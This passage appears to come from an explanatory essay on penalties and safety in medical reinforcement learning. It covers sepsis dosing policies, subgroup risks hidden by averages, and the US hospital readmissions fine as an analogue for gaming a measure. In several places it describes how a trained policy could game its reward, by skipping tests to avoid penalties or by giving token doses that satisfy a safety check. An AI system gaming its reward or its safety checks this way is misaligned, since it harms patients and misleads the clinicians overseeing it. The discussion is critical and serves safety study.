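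A penalty can also make bad care look good. An early sepsis policy by Raghu and colleagues recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients, which the researchers attributed to the small number of severe cases in the data. Gottesman and colleagues offered another explanation, which *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recounts. Doctors had treated these patients aggressively, but the reward subtracted points for high organ-failure scores, so aggressive treatment appeared alongside low rewards. The records contained no severely ill patients whom doctors had left untreated, so the policy couldn't learn that going untreated would have been worse.

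*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* also describes how a policy that decides which tests to order could skip blood tests to avoid penalties for bad results. Under the 2017 sepsis reward, a rise of 2 in lactate subtracts 1.93 points, but skipping the test subtracts nothing if the computer carries the last result forward when there is no new one. This is hypothetical, because the sepsis policies choose only fluids and vasopressors, but it would be hard to spot in a score.

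Deaths are a more trustworthy measure, but by the time the AI Clinician's 90 days are up, many other things have affected the outcome.

### Too much treatment and too little

The delivery robot can always avoid breaking the vase by standing still. A sepsis policy has no equivalent, as the four hazards that Festor and colleagues defined make clear. Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury:

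| Patient's condition | Decision classed as unsafe | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Adequate blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Highest dose of fluid | 37.4% |

A policy that never treated anyone would avoid the second and fourth penalties and incur the other two whenever a patient's blood pressure dropped.

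An advisory system can make no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor. The patient then gets ordinary care, which still includes some mistakes. An automatic insulin pump is less able to fall back this way, because giving no insulin is also a dosing decision.

### When the average hides a small group

Suppose 2% of patients are high-risk. A new policy gains 0.05 points on each of the others and loses 1 point on each high-risk patient. The average changes by

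0.98 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.049 − 0.020 = +0.029

so training favours the new policy. It would do so for any loss below 2.45 points per high-risk patient. A test on 50 patients would also have a 36% chance of including no high-risk patient at all. Something similar happened in the simulated clinics of Murphy and Saenz, where the average rose as high-risk patients did worse.

Dangerous situations can be much rarer than 2%. The third hazard in the table could arise at only 661 of the 984,269 decision points that Festor and colleagues examined. A policy that always made the unsafe choice at those points would lose 30 points each time, but only about 0.02 points per decision on average.

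The same arithmetic applies to any average, and a designer who wanted only the highest average would have no complaint. But few doctors would accept that trade if the lost point meant a death and the 0.05 meant a slightly shorter hospital stay. Reporting results for each risk group exposes the problem, if each group has enough patients for a reliable figure.

### One weight for every patient

Patients can reasonably disagree about a trade-off even when they understand it. Suppose a stronger treatment raises survival from 80% to 85% but leaves 30% of patients with a lasting side effect. If survival is worth 100 points, the treatment gains 5 points and loses 0.3 times the penalty for the side effect, so it is worthwhile only if that penalty is below about 16.7. A patient who puts the side effect at 10 points should accept the treatment and one who puts it at 25 should refuse, so a policy that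 applies the same penalty to both will make the wrong choice for one of them.

Designers could make the weight each patient places on avoiding side effects an input to the policy. That might work for a long illness such as diabetes, but many sepsis patients are too ill to be asked. The patient with lung cancer whose family and doctors chose comfort over further treatment would have needed a different objective altogether.

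Some differences are medical and easier to handle. Festor and colleagues note that doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure after some kinds of bleeding around the brain, so their penalty for high-dose vasopressors could count correct treatment as unsafe. Adding the diagnosis to the state would let the designers exempt those patients.

Even a reward with no loopholes can therefore be the wrong one for a particular patient.

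### Hospital fines for readmissions

American hospitals have faced a penalty of this kind for more than a decade. In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which cuts payments from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. The fines began in October 2012 and first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A return to hospital can be a sign of poor care, but some patients need to come back.

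In its *Mandated report* (2018), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, put the fine for one excess heart failure readmission at almost five times the cost of the original admission, though a hospital's total fine cannot exceed 3% of its basic Medicare payments for inpatients. Between 2010 and 2016, readmissions fell by 2.2 percentage points for heart failure, compared with an average of 0.7 points for conditions outside the programme.

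Researchers disagree about whether more patients died as a result. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, compared 8.3 million hospital stays across four periods between 2005 and 2015. Among heart failure patients, deaths within 30 days of discharge were already rising, by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the programme. They rose by 0.49 points after the programme was announced and by another 0.52 after the fines began, 0.22 and 0.25 points more than the earlier rise. With roughly 800,000 heart failure stays per period, 0.25 points would be about 2,000 deaths. Pneumonia deaths also rose faster than before, while heart attack deaths fell after the announcement.

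Deaths rose mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed. But when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase linked to the fines. They left open whether the programme caused the deaths.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from similar data. They plotted monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014 and checked whether the trend changed at the announcement or at the start of the fines. Heart failure deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007, and the trend did not change significantly at either date.

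That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. These deaths rose by 0.010 points a month after the announcement, compared with 0.004 before it. Over the 30 months before the fines began, the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.06 points to a rise of 0.45. Deaths during heart failure stays had been falling steadily but almost stopped falling in those months. That change was statistically significant, though the decline later resumed.

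MedPAC counted deaths in hospital and afterwards, adjusted for how ill patients were, and found that deaths fell for all three conditions between 2010 and 2016. Heart failure admissions per person had dropped by 14%, so the patients still admitted were probably sicker, which could explain the rise in the unadjusted rate. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that faced stronger and weaker incentives, and credited the programme with a fall in heart attack deaths. He attributed about half of the fall in readmissions to better care and the rest to hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Some of the patients not admitted may not have needed a bed, but a hospital trying to improve its figures would also admit fewer returning patients.

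Hospitals can also keep a returning patient "under observation". The patient may be on the same ward with the same doctors, but Medicare classes the stay as outpatient care, so it doesn't count as a readmission. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the rates with observation stays included, both as first stays and as returns. This reduced the measured fall in readmissions for the three conditions from 1.48 to 0.66 percentage points, which was no longer larger than the fall for other conditions.

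The rise in observation stays may not be an attempt by hospitals to avoid fines. *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program On Readmission* (2018) compared heart failure patients who returned just before and just after the 30-day cut-off, after which the incentive disappears, and found no overall effect on observation stays. Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, found that these stays grew at nearly the same rate for conditions with and without fines. Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023), in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, attribute the rise to changes in Medicare's rules and in how hospitals deliver care. They add that the programme misses nearly one in five returns to hospital for the conditions it covers.

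So part of the improvement came from what the measure left out, even if no hospital set out to cheat. A trained policy can also game a penalty without intending to. The parallel is limited because hospital staff have professional duties and can see when a patient needs a bed, while a policy responds only to its reward. But these researchers had millions of records and still couldn't agree on whether a penalty had caused deaths, and a hospital checking one treatment policy would have far fewer. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, extends the fines to sepsis readmissions from fiscal year 2030.

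### A safety case for the AI Clinician

Medicine already has protections that a boat race lacks, which is a reason not to be especially alarmed. Doctors can reject bad advice, designers can block dangerous actions, and regulators can keep a product off the market. Festor and colleagues were working towards a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which is the kind of evidence a regulator might want.

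Doctors had made one of the four unsafe decisions at 2.2% of the recorded decision points. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 2.0%, and the version retrained with the 30-point penalty at 1.9%. The retrained version would have made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors, but the original, which had no penalty, would already have achieved about half of that reduction.

The test used the same definitions of "unsafe" as the penalty. When blood pressure is very low, the first penalty applies only if the patient gets no vasopressor, so even the smallest dose avoids it. After retraining, the policy recommended more low-dose vasopressors. Festor and colleagues plausibly suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure, but giving token doses to avoid the penalty would produce the same figures. To tell which happened, a doctor would have to check whether the doses were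 large enough for each patient.

The doctors' decisions weren't all mistakes either. The patients whose low blood pressure they left untreated tended to be less ill in other ways, and some were probably near the end of life.

The estimated benefits are less believable. Off-policy evaluation gave the original policy a return of 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. On the original scale, a return of 99.5 means that almost nobody dies, which is implausible for any dosing policy. Festor and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept and say it needs testing at the bedside. The most useful part of their work may be the written list of hazards and thresholds, because it is easier for other doctors to dispute a threshold than a trained network.

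A doctor reviewing the policy would notice a large dose of fluid for a patient recovering well from heart surgery, but may miss a dose that is slightly too low in every window, because it can look reasonable each time. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of cases, so they might not object to a policy that did the same. Restricting the policy to small changes, as in the ventilator study, wouldn't prevent repeated underdosing either.

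### Which systems have treated patients

Reinforcement learning has been used to treat real patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses. Its developers tested it in simulation, then compared its doses with those of doctors, and finally used it to treat 16 patients. Their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had severe low blood sugar.

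The improvement is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group, so some of it may have come from other care. The trial was also too small to rule out uncommon harms. If 2% of patients are high-risk, a trial of 16 has a 72% chance of including none of them.

Other systems are further from use in patients. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of insulin pumps that don't need to be told about meals in advance, describes a reinforcement-learned method tested on virtual patients. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies and found none in which a reinforcement-learned policy had operated autonomously on a living person. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or the kind of evaluation that regulators expect. Regulation may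 be keeping these robots out of operating theatres, but few researchers are producing the evidence that would justify their use.

Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, built a system to advise teams who support low-income patients with complex needs. It recommends help with housing, food or a chronic illness, for example. It uses penalties and also blocks unsuitable choices. They estimated that it would cut the share of patients with an emergency visit or hospital stay from 58% to 46%, with no patients worse off. A model predicted these outcomes from records, and nobody observed them. The measure also resembles the one behind the hospital fines, because a patient who needed a hospital and stayed away would count as a success.

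None of these studies documents a patient harmed by a policy that had gamed its penalty, and most couldn't have, because their policies never treated anyone. Such a harm would also be hard to recognise. A sepsis patient who died after a gamed policy recommended too little treatment would look much like the many who die despite good care, and investigators would have to compare many such deaths before they suspected the reward.
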